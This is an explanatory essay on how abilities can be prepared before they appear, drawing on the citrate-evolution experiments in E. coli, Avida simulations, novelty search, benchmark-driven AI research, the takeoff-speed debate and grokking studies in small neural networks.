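In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012), Blount, Barrick and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 29 clones and divided the history of the trait into three stages. Potentiation produced a genetic background in which a mutation could produce the new ability. Actualization was the mutation that made the ability appear, and refinement made it strong enough to be useful.

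Actualization is the easiest stage to identify. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and placed one copy of *citT* next to a promoter, a kind of genetic switch, that is active when oxygen is present. To test whether this caused the trait, Blount and colleagues built the same arrangement into a potentiated clone that could not use citrate. The altered cells could barely use it. They took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate after the glucose ran out, and in the long-term experiment they would have had less than a day. Even so, they had an advantage of about 1% over the unaltered clone when the two grew together.

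Extra copies of the new arrangement improved the cell's use of citrate, as did a mutation that switched on a second transport gene, *dctA*. The cell releases a useful compound, usually succinate, for each citrate it takes in, and the *dctA* protein lets it recover that compound.

Potentiation was harder to study because it produced no known trait to look for. So the researchers supplied the missing component by inserting many copies of the switched-on *citT* gene into the founding strain and into one clone from each of the three branches of the population. All four could then grow on citrate. The founding strain and the clones from two of the branches grew slowly and erratically, but the clone from the branch that later evolved citrate use grew much faster and more consistently. Earlier mutations in that branch had evidently made the transporter more useful once it was switched on.

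The replay results are consistent with this. In the branch that later evolved citrate use, 8 of the 37 clones tested produced citrate users, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two branches. The founding strain produced none, so Blount and colleagues inferred at least two potentiating mutations, one before the branches separated and one after.

Supplying the missing component gave a clear result in days, whereas the replays took weeks or years and mostly failed. But the researchers could supply it only because they already knew what it was. The experiment also showed that the founding strain could grow on citrate, though poorly, if it had enough of the transporter. So the earlier mutations helped but were not strictly necessary.

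### One mutation under different tests

Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, identified a likely potentiating mutation, called *gltA1*. It increases the activity of citrate synthase, an enzyme that makes citrate inside the cell. They first detected it in the population at generation 25,000, thousands of generations before citrate use appeared. Its effect depended on which bacteria carried it and what they had to eat:

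| Bacteria | Test | Effect of *gltA1* |
|---|---|---|
| Founding strain with the *dctA* mutation added | Growth in the usual medium | None visible |
| Two clones from generation 25,000 | Competition in the usual medium | About 3.5% advantage in one, none detected in the other |
| The same two clones | Competition with acetate added | Advantage in both |
| Founding strain | Growth with acetate added | Harmful |
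| Founding strain with the *dctA* mutation and a working citrate transporter | Growth in the usual medium | Strongly harmful |

*E. coli* releases acetate as waste while growing on glucose and feeds on it afterwards. By generation 25,000, the population had gained other mutations that improved its use of acetate, and *gltA1* was useful in combination with them. Natural selection could therefore favour *gltA1* for reasons unrelated to the citrate in the flask. Quandt and colleagues conclude that the mutation later helped keep the first, weak citrate users from dying out.

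Once the bacteria could use citrate well, *gltA1* slowed their growth. New mutations in the same gene then spread and reduced the enzyme's activity below its original level. A researcher who examined only the bacteria that used citrate well might have concluded that high enzyme activity hindered the ability, when it had earlier helped the ability persist.

The mutation also had measurable effects before citrate use appeared, but a researcher would have needed to choose the right strain and food to detect them. Even then, a benefit on acetate would not by itself have suggested that citrate use was coming.

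### Potential that falls as well as rises

Leon and colleagues found that the population's progress toward citrate use before the last mutation was less steady than the account so far suggests. They inserted a single switched-on copy of *citT*, matching the first successful mutation, into the founding strain and 23 later clones. They then measured whether it helped each one compete in the experiment's usual medium.

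In the genetic background where citrate use evolved, the new gene gave an advantage of about 2.4%. It also seemed to give the founding strain an advantage of about 1%, although this was close to the smallest difference the method could detect. Among the 23 later clones, it clearly helped four and harmed eleven, five of them by more than 20%. None benefited significantly more than the founding strain.

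One of the severely harmed clones carried *gltA1* and had gained 3.5% from it in Quandt and colleagues' test. *gltA1* contributed to the eventual success, but it was not enough to make the next step useful in this clone. The clone's other mutations also mattered.

Leon and colleagues attribute the delay partly to competition. Early in the experiment, many available mutations greatly improved growth on glucose, so bacteria that gained 1% from citrate would probably have been outcompeted before they could improve. Some lineages then acquired mutations that made the first step towards citrate use harmful. In the successful lineage, later mutations made that step beneficial again. By then, adaptation to glucose had slowed enough for a weak citrate user to survive.

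These results are compatible with the replays, because Leon and colleagues measured how useful the first step was in competition, while the replays on plates measured how often cells produced descendants that could grow on citrate alone. But the results do change the meaning of potentiation. Part of what made the ability reachable was a change in the surrounding competition, which examining one clone's genome would not reveal. A system can also move further from an ability during ordinary improvement at something else, so its most recent version is not always the closest.

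### The challenge from direct selection

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the experimental conditions caused the long wait. They grew bacteria with citrate as the only food, or with a little glucose or glycerol added and a week between transfers instead of a day. They obtained 46 independent citrate users, some within 12 to 100 generations. The mutations were the same kind as in Lenski's experiment, and a strain without *citT* produced no citrate users.

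Most of the mutants came from K-12, a different strain of *E. coli*, but six came from the founding strain of Lenski's experiment, each after 63 days. These six matter most to the question of hidden precursors because the founding strain had none of the mutations that accumulated during the long-term experiment.

Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, proposed that the delay occurred because selection for growth on citrate kept stopping and starting, and that no neutral preparatory mutation was needed. Bacteria often duplicate stretches of DNA by accident, and an extra copy of the citrate genes may slightly improve growth on citrate even before a new promoter switches one of them on. But cells easily lose such duplications, which also tend to slow growth on glucose. Under daily transfers, the bacteria have only citrate left once the glucose runs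 out, until the researchers discard 99% of them and give the rest fresh glucose. A cell with a helpful duplication will probably lose it, or lose out to its rivals, before it can improve further. A week between transfers gives it time to multiply and acquire the next mutation.

Blount and Lenski answered on Lenski's blog, and Sandwalk's *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016) quotes their reply. They accepted the data but disputed the interpretation. Their own replays had sometimes produced citrate users within weeks, with the right genetic background and plates containing citrate. Conditions that speed up the evolution of a trait don't change how slow and rare it was under the original conditions. They also pointed out that most of the new experiments had used a different starting strain.

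Much of the public argument was about Van Hofwegen and colleagues' claim that the bacteria had evolved no "new genetic information". Taylor's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* described the debate as more about semantics than science. That is fair for the argument over "information", but whether earlier mutations changed the bacteria's chances of evolving the ability is an empirical question.

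Two of the critics, Minnich and Hovde, responded to another team's computer model of the experiment in a 2025 letter, *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*. They argue that a small deletion stops Lenski's strain from switching on *dctA*, so it needs one mutation to activate *citT* and another to repair its use of succinate, while K-12 needs only the first. They estimate the chance of getting both mutations at about one in 100 trillion, and say the experiment had produced roughly 100 trillion cells by generation 33,000. They conclude that ordinary odds explain the delay, and that all twelve flasks would probably have gained the ability quickly if Lenski had chosen K-12.

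The missing *dctA* activity is a good explanation for why strong citrate use was slow to evolve in this strain. It doesn't explain the difference between early and late clones in the replays, because they all descended from the same founder, which lacked that activity. Stop-start selection also doesn't explain why later clones succeeded more often on plates where citrate was the only food throughout. The prediction about K-12 still needs a test with daily transfers, since the critics' fast results came from longer periods of selection.

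The critics have therefore weakened the claims that citrate use required a hidden preparatory change and that the need for one explains most of the 15-year delay. The founding strain can gain the ability without such a change if conditions favour it strongly enough. A narrower claim still holds. Under the same conditions, some ancestors were more likely than others to gain the ability, although a growth test on citrate would have scored them all at zero. This difference in likelihood is enough for the earlier mutations to count as enabling changes.

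The dispute also shows that how close a system is to an ability depends on the training or selection that follows. The founding strain was far from citrate use under daily transfers and much closer under weekly ones. Anyone who reports this distance should therefore specify the further training or selection they have in mind.

### Old parts with new uses

In *Exaptation—a missing term in the science of form* (1982), the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba gave the name "exaptations" to features that are useful now but that natural selection did not originally shape for their present use. Such features may have served another purpose before, or none at all.

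The mammalian middle ear is a standard example. Its three small bones carry vibrations from the eardrum to the inner ear. Two of them, the hammer and the anvil, descend from bones that formed the jaw joint in the distant ancestors of mammals. As a new jaw joint took over, the old bones became smaller and specialised in hearing. Someone studying how those ancestors chewed would have examined these bones without learning what they would later become.

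Exaptation is the use of an existing feature for a new purpose, while potentiation makes a later ability more likely. The *citT* gene, a component of the new ability, is an example of exaptation because its protein carried citrate without oxygen before the bacteria used it when oxygen was present. The *gltA1* mutation is an example of both. It spread because it improved the use of acetate, and it later helped the first citrate users survive.

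In *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through metabolic systems*, Barve and Wagner (2013) used simulations to examine how often selection for one ability produces others as a by-product. They represented each metabolism as a set of chemical reactions and calculated whether those reactions could make everything a cell needs from a single carbon source. They generated random metabolisms by repeatedly swapping reactions, keeping only the metabolisms that could still sustain a cell on a chosen carbon source.

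The metabolisms could typically live on several other foods as well, though nothing in the procedure had selected for this. Some of those required to live on glucose could also live on as many as 44 others. This is because reactions form a network. A pathway that turns glucose into the parts of a cell passes through many intermediate compounds, and a cell that can convert another food into one of them can use the rest of the pathway.

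These extra abilities are unexpressed abilities rather than enabling changes, and a tester could easily find them by trying the other foods. A benchmark with only glucose tests would miss them, however many tests it had.

The simulations probably overstate what real cells would do, because they assume that a cell can use any reaction it has whenever it needs to. Lenski's founding strain had a gene for transporting citrate but couldn't feed on citrate, because the gene was switched off. A living cell may therefore need further mutations before it can do everything the simulations show its reactions make possible.

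### How far the comparison with AI goes

Evolution experiments show that hidden precursors can exist and how researchers can look for them, but not how common they are in trained models, because training works differently from evolution.

Bacteria change by random mutation, and much of the wait in Lenski's experiment was for a rare mutation to occur and then survive. Experiments on digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, also rely on random mutation. Ordinary neural network training adjusts every weight to reduce the loss, so it can strengthen a slightly useful component without waiting for a random change. Reinforcement learning is more like the bacterial case, since it can reward a success only after the model happens to produce one.

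Competition is another difference. In Leon and colleagues' account, rivals that grew better on glucose could eliminate a weak citrate user. A typical training run adjusts one model, so no rivals can displace it, although developers may discard a checkpoint that scores poorly. The rewards also differ. Almost all the reward in the flask came from growing on glucose, whereas a language model trains on text about a wide range of subjects, so many components of a later ability may reduce the loss directly.

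Developers can also train directly for an ability they want, much as Van Hofwegen and colleagues selected for citrate use. Lenski left the bacteria to evolve in a fixed environment, so the 15-year wait in his experiment is a poor guide to how long an AI model might remain close to an ability without gaining it. A model that shows no sign of an ability during general training could acquire it quickly once someone trains for it.

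The bacterial results also come from a single success in twelve populations, so they are little help in estimating how often an enabling change leads to a new ability. Researchers need evidence from language models themselves, and Schulz's twin experiment provides some directly, though on a small scale.

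## What happens when only the final ability is rewarded?

Computer simulations let researchers choose which abilities to reward and record every ancestor, whereas biologists studying bacteria have to reconstruct the steps between frozen samples. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used such a simulation to study how a difficult ability evolves. The ability evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler abilities were also rewarded, and in none of 50 when it was the only ability rewarded.

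### Programs that evolve

In the simulation, called Avida, small computer programs copy themselves and compete for space. Each program is a loop of instructions drawn from 26 types. Every population started as 3,600 identical copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do nothing else useful. Copying errors produced random mutations, and programs that ran faster left more descendants.

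A program could run faster by performing logic functions on 32-digit binary numbers. One of the simplest, NAND, compares two numbers and gives 0 wherever both have a 1, and 1 everywhere else. The hardest, EQU, gives 1 wherever the two digits match and 0 wherever they differ. Only NAND has its own instruction, so programs have to build the other functions from it. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

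A function that needs at least *n* NAND operations multiplied a program's speed by 2^*n*, so NAND doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. But the program had to get all 32 digits right, and 31 correct digits earned nothing. The reward for each function was therefore an end-to-end score, and partial credit for EQU could come only through the simpler functions. The researchers varied which of those earned a reward:

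| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The middle row covers all 36 ways of leaving out one or two of the simpler functions, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved in at least one of the ten populations in every case, and the drop from 46% to 34% could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

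The populations in the last row tried 21.5 million different programs on average, compared with 12.2 million when every function earned a reward, so a lack of searching doesn't explain their failure. But a mutation that produced NAND gave them no advantage, so selection did not help it persist while other mutations built on it. EQU was clearly much less likely to evolve in these populations, but fifty failures can't prove that it was impossible. By the 3/*n* rule, a success rate of up to about 6% per population would fit the result.

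Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a hard function that programs could build from easier, useful ones. They answered that evolutionary theory requires this. This is fair for evolution, but the complaint matters more when applying the result to AI. The researchers knew from logic which simpler functions could lead to EQU, while a developer often doesn't know the components of a new ability. The middle row is somewhat reassuring, because it shows that the list of rewarded components did not have to be complete.

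Avida is also much simpler than life, but some of its results carry over. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* cites an Avida finding that, at high mutation rates, programs that copy slowly but tolerate mutations can outcompete faster, more fragile ones. Researchers later extended that work to viruses in the laboratory.

### One population's path to EQU

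Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population's line of descent from the founder to the most common program at the end of the experiment, counting a step each time a program differed from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 increased fitness (the expected rate of reproduction), 48 had no effect on it and 18 reduced it.

The mutation at step 110, one of the most harmful, destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs had the resulting genome, but one of their offspring gained EQU through a single mutation that also destroyed AND, another simple function. Under the reward rules, losing NAND halved the program's speed. The next mutation multiplied its speed by 32 for gaining EQU and divided it by 4 for losing AND, a net eightfold gain.

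The first program to perform EQU needed the harmful mutation to do so, even though the mutation had reduced the program's other abilities when it arrived. When the researchers reversed the mutation in that program, EQU disappeared, so the mutation had not survived only because EQU happened to appear in the same program.

They also replaced each of the program's 60 instructions, one at a time, with an instruction that did nothing. For 35 of the instructions, the replacement stopped the program from performing EQU. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. Evolution had added 27 of the 35 since the founder, and all but one of these were in place before any program in the lineage performed EQU. One step before it could perform EQU, the program would still have scored zero on it, despite having almost all the necessary instructions.

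### Would tests of the simpler functions have given a warning?

Tests of this lineage on the simpler functions would have shown a decline just before the advance, with NAND lost at step 110 and AND at step 111. The population average would probably have shown no change at step 110, because only two programs out of thousands had the mutation.

The same tests would have been more useful over a longer period. The founder performed none of the simpler functions, but the programs one step before EQU in the 23 successful populations performed between four and eight of them, with a median of seven. A rising count was therefore a sign that a population had gained useful components. The reliability of that sign is less clear, because the paper gives no matching counts for the 27 populations that never evolved EQU. If many of them also reached seven functions, a rising count would often have been a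 false alarm. The timing also varied widely, with EQU appearing after 51 steps in one population and 721 in another.

None of the eight simpler functions was essential, since each was missing from at least one of the 23 programs that were one step from EQU. Counting how many a program had was therefore a safer guide than testing for any one of them.

The mutation just before EQU appeared was harmful in only five of the 23 populations, and in three of those, reversing it eliminated EQU. In 20 of the 23, a simpler function disappeared at the same time as EQU appeared. An evaluator who tested only the simpler functions could have mistaken the arrival of the most advanced ability for a setback.

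Such a score is more dangerous when people use it as a goal. A developer who always kept the program that performed the simpler functions best would have discarded the one at step 110.

### When a score leads the wrong way

Rewarding only EQU gave evolution no direction. A graded score can cause a different problem by rewarding steps that lead to a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if following the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. They compare it to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, the person must first push their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards.

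The test used simulated robots in mazes, steered by small neural networks. An evolutionary algorithm copied and mutated the networks with the highest scores. The usual score measured how close a robot finished to the goal in a straight line. But the mazes had dead ends near the goal, so a robot stuck in one scored better than a robot partway along the correct route.

Their alternative, called novelty search, ignores closeness to the goal and rewards behaviour unlike anything seen before. It works in four steps:

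1. Record where each robot finishes.
2. Compare that position with those of the current robots and an archive of earlier, unusual ones.
3. Give the robot a novelty score, *ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, *μᵢ*), which is its average distance from the *k* most similar results.
4. Breed from the robots with the highest scores, and add any sufficiently new result to the archive.

The goal is used only to decide when to stop. As a control, Lehman and Stanley also ran the algorithm with random scores.

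| Maze | Runs solved by rewarding closeness | Runs solved by rewarding novelty | Runs solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, novelty search took about 18,000 attempts on average, while searching by the closeness score took about 56,000. In the hard maze, following the closeness score was no better than choosing at random.

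Novelty search failed without the maze's outer walls, because a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside. The method depends on an environment that limits how many different things a robot can do, and on how the designer describes behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley recorded only a robot's distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because robots in very different places could be the same distance from it. Recording each robot's position 200 times during a run caused no significant loss of performance.

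Choosing to record positions builds some knowledge of the task into the method, since the task is to reach a position. Lehman and Stanley also note that novelty search does not refine a solution once it finds one, and that it may not suit problems such as pattern classification, where the environment places few limits on behaviour. They warn against concluding that novelty search is simply "better".

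The second experiment, with a simulated two-legged robot, shows how a graded score can miss a component. Walking requires moving the legs rhythmically, but a robot that has just developed this movement usually falls over, so it scores poorly on distance travelled. About 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the distance runs settled on movements of fewer than four steps. Robots from novelty search travelled an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for those from the distance score. The best novelty robot travelled 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best from the distance score.

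*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes more broadly that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a score based on it can guide the search. The maze suggests why. A score based on distance along the corridors would not have led robots into dead ends, but the designer must already know the route to calculate it. Nobody knows the route to an ability that no system has yet reached. Still, the evidence comes from evolving small networks, and ordinary neural network training searches differently.

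### Keeping agents that are not the best

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system tests each new version on coding benchmarks and keeps an archive of varied agents. It picks agents from across this archive to produce new versions, so it can follow many lines of development at once. Its score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another coding benchmark.

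The benchmark score may still be a poor way to choose which agents to build on. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose developers found that an agent's benchmark performance did not match its potential for improving itself. They therefore judge an agent by the combined performance of all its descendants. This method resembles the replays of frozen bacteria and has the same drawback, because an agent's potential can't be measured until its descendants exist.

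### Benchmarks as the reward for research

Research communities select ideas too, by deciding what to publish and fund. In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that AI research relies too heavily on one selection rule, better benchmark scores. They apply exaptation to ideas, which can find an important new use only if someone keeps them alive until then. In their view, benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax" by making it harder for work whose value becomes clear only later to survive.

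They describe several ways this happens. Competing on benchmarks takes computing power and engineering staff, which limits who can take part. Researchers also favour problems where scores can rise in small steps. Someone with a new approach has to compete against methods that others have spent years tuning. The benchmarks also measure only what people already know they want.

Lotfi and colleagues expect the harm to grow as the field turns from making systems capable to making them safe, aligned with human values and interpretable. Whether a photograph contains a bird has a right answer no matter who judges, but people still dispute what counts as safe or aligned. After decades of experience, researchers have some confidence that capability benchmarks track real progress, but they have no comparable evidence for safety benchmarks.

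One historical case is the fall and rise of neural networks. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, support vector machines, a rival method for classifying data, looked stronger on the benchmarks of the day, and most researchers turned to them. A few kept working on neural networks. Better training methods, more data and graphics chips later made these networks the basis of modern AI.

Machine translation followed a similar course. Researchers had tried neural approaches by 1997, but statistical systems dominated for years. Neural systems began to beat them on benchmarks only after the necessary computing power, data and training methods had matured.

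In both cases, the benchmarks may have accurately measured the methods as they then existed. Neural networks needed hardware and data that were not yet available, so more attention might not have made them succeed much sooner. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks eventually confirmed the value of neural translation, and claim only that selection by benchmark can delay such changes. Their account of support vector machines is also inconsistent. They first say that the field followed the benchmarks, but later that it moved "despite available connectionist results" (results from neural networks). If the second version is right, fashion may have influenced the field more than benchmark scores did.

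A third case, the first paper on generative adversarial networks, is weaker still. These systems train one network to produce realistic data by competing with another. One reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

#### Proposals and objections

Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but add other ways for work to succeed. Conferences could score papers under several separate rules, such as novelty and benchmark performance, and accept the best under each. They could choose partly at random among papers of nearly equal quality, and treat strong disagreement between reviewers as a possible sign of an important new idea. They could also give more space to research on evaluation. Funders could give exploratory work a limited period of protection and track the results.

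One objection is that benchmarks have been very successful, with results including the protein-prediction system AlphaFold and modern language models. Lotfi and colleagues reply that benchmarks selected well from ideas that earlier exploration had produced, including neural networks, which survived two "AI winters" when interest and funding dried up. They add that the success of benchmarks in improving capabilities is no evidence that they will succeed with safety.

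The first part of this reply is not very convincing. They say themselves that the field had no shared standards of evaluation before 1987, yet it had an AI winter in the 1970s and was heading for another. Varied evaluation evidently did not protect neural networks from neglect, and they survived the later dominance of benchmarks. The second part is stronger, because a score can track one goal well and another badly. But it mainly supports checking whether safety tests measure what people care about, and doesn't establish that benchmarks are eliminating the ideas that safety research will need.

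A second objection is that nobody could prove the theory wrong, because lost ideas can't be observed. All the historical examples eventually succeeded. Lotfi and colleagues admit this and compare the problem to conservation. Biologists can't say which extinct species would have proved essential, but many people still accept the case for protecting biodiversity. Lotfi and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Klinger and others, which found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing.

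The comparison gives a reason to preserve some variety, but it doesn't show how much to spend on it. The field may also have narrowed because researchers dropped ideas that don't work. Lotfi and colleagues accept that computing costs, the influence of industry and agreement on effective methods may all have contributed. In Avida, researchers could rerun history under a different reward, which nobody can do for a research field. As a partial substitute, conferences or funders could choose at random among similar applications, as the paper proposes, and researchers could then compare what later happened to the accepted and rejected ideas.

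### The leap from chimpanzees to humans

Lotfi and colleagues worry about a field that pursues one kind of target, but Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks steadily pursuing a target is a reason to expect fewer surprises. The argument is about how suddenly AI will become extremely powerful. Humans became far more capable than their ancestors within a few million years of separating from chimpanzees, which is fast for evolution. Some people infer that AI could make a similar leap.

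Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues instead for a more gradual rise, partly because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Richard Ngo's critique, *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, quotes the passage about chimpanzees at length. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or building up culture.
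2. A few simple changes might therefore have greatly improved these abilities, without evolution having had much reason to make them.
3. Evolution tends to improve gradually at whatever it selects for, while other abilities can change very quickly.
4. AI developers will select for usefulness throughout, so usefulness should improve more smoothly.

If this is right, we can learn little from the human leap about abilities that people actively try to improve. Christiano accepts that the skills that matter can change suddenly while a single neural network is being trained, but denies that this happens to the AI field as a whole.

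Ngo doubts that evolution missed something simple or that people would do better. Culture may have been little use to chimpanzees until their other abilities improved. Suppose people pass a skill along a chain, and each copies it correctly with probability *p*. The chain lasts 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average, including the first failure. That is 10 attempts at 90% accuracy and 20 at 95%. So a small gain in accuracy can make culture much more valuable, and a sudden leap could follow even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along.

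Under the heading *Are there simple changes to chimps*, a commenter on Ngo's post replied that such changes almost certainly existed, since humans did evolve. On this view, the important question is whether AI developers would overlook comparable changes.

Ngo thinks researchers might overlook important ideas. For example, they largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of early networks. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could benefit chimpanzees. If computing power becomes much cheaper before someone discovers a neglected idea, the discovery could produce a larger jump in ability than it would have earlier.

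Developers may also be unable to select for exactly what they want. They might train systems on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that the resulting skills carry over to other work, as happened with the language model GPT-3. The training process could then miss an important ability for much the same reason that evolution did. Ngo gave only about a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI, but described his estimates as very rough. Overall, he found Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing.

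Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects a different argument based on the same history. According to that argument, evolution produced human brains, which then gained abilities much faster than evolution could supply them, and AI training will likewise produce something that improves much faster than training can improve it.

The Avida results partly support each side. They count against the idea that an ability will arrive gradually just because something selects for it. EQU earned the largest reward from the start, yet it never appeared unless simpler functions were also rewarded, and when it did appear, it appeared all at once. A nearly correct version of EQU earned no reward, so Christiano's point about slightly worse versions did not apply to it. But when the simpler functions were rewarded, programs became fitter in many steps before EQU appeared, which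 is closer to how Christiano expects usefulness to increase.

Ngo notes that people can make AI's overall usefulness rise even more smoothly by doing the parts of a job that a system can't yet do. But a smooth rise in overall usefulness gives little reassurance that a particular ability will improve smoothly if developers neither measure it nor aim for it. By Christiano's own account, the features of a technology that nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time.

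## Do neural networks build parts of an ability before showing it?

Some neural networks do. In several small ones, researchers have watched the mechanism behind an ability form over a long stretch of training while the test score stayed flat. But they usually learned what to watch by analyzing a network that already had the ability, which an evaluator waiting for a new ability can't do. The evidence from language models is thinner, and some researchers who looked for hidden progress found little or none.

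### Grokking

A network sometimes memorises its training examples early and only much later starts getting new examples right. Researchers call this grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies it in a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind language models. The network had to do modular addition, which here meant taking two numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

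Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when it rose to nearly 100%.

They then took the finished network apart and found that it adds by rotating around a circle:

1. It turns each number *a* into a position on a circle, given by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and *k* is a whole number that sets the frequency.
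2. It combines the positions of *a* and *b* using the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and the matching one for sines. This gives the position of *a* + *b*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which equals 1 for the right answer and less for every other.
4. It does this for five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

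A single frequency would barely separate the right answer, which scores 1, from the closest wrong answers, which score 0.998. The closest wrong answers are different numbers at each frequency, so only the right answer scores 1 on all five.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies from the network's output. Deleting any one of the five made the network's predictions much worse, while deleting all the others cut its loss by 70%. This is strong evidence that the finished network uses the algorithm.

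### Three phases behind a flat test score

The deletion tests also provided two progress measures. **Restricted loss** is the network's loss when researchers keep only the five key frequencies in its output, plus a constant. It falls as the general algorithm starts to work. **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples when researchers delete only the five key frequencies. A network that has only memorised its examples barely uses those frequencies, so its excluded loss stays low. Excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm, even for sums it had memorised.

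Nanda and colleagues computed both measures throughout training and found three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

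The circuit, a set of parts in the network that work together, formed over about 8,000 epochs while the training and test losses stayed flat. It did not improve the test score because the memorised solution was still adding noise to the answers. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks all the weights, then removed the memorised solution because the general algorithm could do the same job with smaller weights.

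The long delay depended on the training set-up. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure, and with enough training data, the training and test losses fell together.

Nobody could have computed restricted or excluded loss during the first run, because the five frequencies came from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, reports that researchers usually analyse the completed mechanism first, then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. Working out an algorithm on paper beforehand might not have helped either. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), transformers solve modular addition with one of two algorithms, "Clock" or "Pizza", so a measure designed for one could miss the other.

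Nanda and colleagues also tracked two quantities that require less hindsight to measure. One was how concentrated the network's weights were in a few frequencies, whichever those were. This rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already dropping. The other was the total size of the weights, which fell smoothly throughout circuit formation. Researchers can measure it without knowing anything about the task, but they can't tell from a fall in it what the network is learning.

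They describe their measures as specific to small networks on one task, and say they cannot predict when the jump will come. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach to a wider family of mathematical operations. It had to generalise the method because Fourier transforms, which split a signal into frequencies, suit only modular addition.

### Hidden progress on parities

Progress can be hidden even when a network has nothing to memorise. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found a similar plateau in networks that saw new examples at every step. Each example was a string of *n* random bits. The answer depended on whether *k* particular bits contained an even or odd number of ones, and the network had to discover which bits mattered.

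If three bits out of 50 matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. Accuracy can't be used to narrow down the right set, because a guess based on two correct bits and one wrong bit is exactly as accurate as a coin toss. In most of the networks, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped abruptly.

The network does not seem to have been searching at random until it got lucky. A random search sometimes succeeds very early, but in a million training runs, none finished much faster than the typical run. Networks that started from the same weights but saw different examples also took similar amounts of time.

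Barak and colleagues' explanation starts with the small adjustments that training makes to the weight on each bit. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the answer is the product of the *k* relevant bits. In the simplest case they analyse, the average adjustment to a bit's weight depends on the answer multiplied by that bit. Multiplying by a relevant bit cancels that bit from the answer, leaving a product of *k* − 1 bits. Multiplying by an irrelevant bit gives a product of *k* + 1 bits. The network's initial response is like a majority vote over all the bits, which correlates more strongly with the shorter product, so relevant bits receive slightly larger adjustments. They call this difference a Fourier gap. It is too small to affect the network's answers at first, but it builds up over many steps.

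One measure of this build-up was the largest change in any single weight since training began. It grew gradually while the loss was flat, and it behaved differently in a network trained on noise.

Researchers could have chosen this quantity in advance, because it came from a theory of how training works and computing it requires only the starting weights. But it shows that the network is learning something without showing what. The Fourier gap is more specific, but calculating it requires knowing which bits matter, and that is the solution to the task.

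The plateau also depended on the network's design. In two of the designs Barak and colleagues tried, the error on the same task fell steadily from the start.

### How induction heads form

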